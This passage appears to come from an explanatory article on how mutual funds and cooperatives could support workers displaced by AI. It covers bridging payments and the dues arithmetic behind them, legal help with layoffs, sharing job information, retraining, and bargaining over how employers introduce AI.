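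Smart, a Belgian cooperative with tens of thousands of members, formally employs freelancers for the jobs they invoice through it. A freelance designer who uses Smart gets paid even if her client is late. She and the cooperative pay social security contributions on her wages, so she can qualify for public unemployment benefits. Smart takes on the fairly small and predictable risk of unpaid invoices and leaves unemployment insurance to the state. Many freelancers would gain more from this arrangement than from an unemployment fund of their own, but it works only where public insurance is worth joining.

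American film and television workers have relief funds for financial emergencies. The Writers Guild of America West lends money to writers in difficulty, but a loan is a poor form of help for someone whose occupation may not recover. During the 2023 actors' strike, a charity linked to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA raised more than $15 million for emergency grants. Much of it came from film stars, and few translators or accountants have colleagues rich enough to donate a million dollars. Split equally among the union's roughly 160,000 members, the money would have come to less than $100 each, so the charity could give useful amounts only by concentrating on people in urgent need.

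### What a fund can do without a large reserve

A small fund could make short bridging payments while members waited for state benefit or looked for work. If it paid $500 a week for eight weeks, a claim would cost $4,000. If 3% of members claimed in a year, each working member would pay $124 in dues that year. If 15% claimed, dues would rise to $706, or about $59 a month. That is unwelcome but bearable, and the eight-week limit keeps the cost from growing if members stay out of work longer.

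Members with savings might prefer the fund to start paying after three months of unemployment. In ordinary times, about half of those who lost their jobs would have found work by then, so the fund could pay the rest twice as much for the same dues. If AI displaced many people at once, far more than half might still be unemployed after three months, and might remain so for a long time. Starting payments later therefore suits a fund backed by public money, but a fund without that backing is safer paying early and for a short period.

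When many members lose their jobs at once, a fund can provide legal help more easily than cash. Large American employers generally have to give sixty days' notice of a mass layoff, and a lawyer can check whether a company has done so and whether its severance terms are fair. If 500 people receive the same severance agreement, the lawyer has to do most of the work on it only once. A thousand members paying $50 a year would give a fund $50,000, enough for a hundred hours of advice at $500 an hour.

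The fund could also share information about jobs at little expense. Members could report vacancies, real pay offers and which employers were replacing staff with AI, much as union members once wrote openings in a book at the pub. The fund could then warn members while they still had time to save or apply elsewhere. Such warnings could also prompt outsiders to join, so the fund would still need a waiting period.

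Members can also share the cost of retraining, since a course costs little more for fifty people than for five, though it cannot create vacancies. The *Union of the Future Unemployed*, an American project for technology workers, offers mentoring from senior engineers and material on how to build and evaluate AI systems. It also helps people form cooperatives and seek public contracts in Tulsa and New York. The project campaigns for basic income support during retraining, which it could hardly fund itself.

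A fund could save more money by preventing claims if its members had some influence over how employers introduced AI. They could ask for advance notice, training before a new system arrives, and a promise to reduce staff through retirements instead of dismissals. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in their 2023 contract, including a rule that a studio can't require a writer to use it. Ramamurti calls the screenwriters an exception and notes that workers might want different things from such a bargain, and that some would welcome AI without extra pay if it took over tedious tasks.

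American law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. Freelancers have less protection. If independent translators jointly refused to work below an agreed rate, as the Engineers did, they could be breaking competition law. They can still share information about contracts and campaign for a change in the law, and a mutual fund could pay for both.
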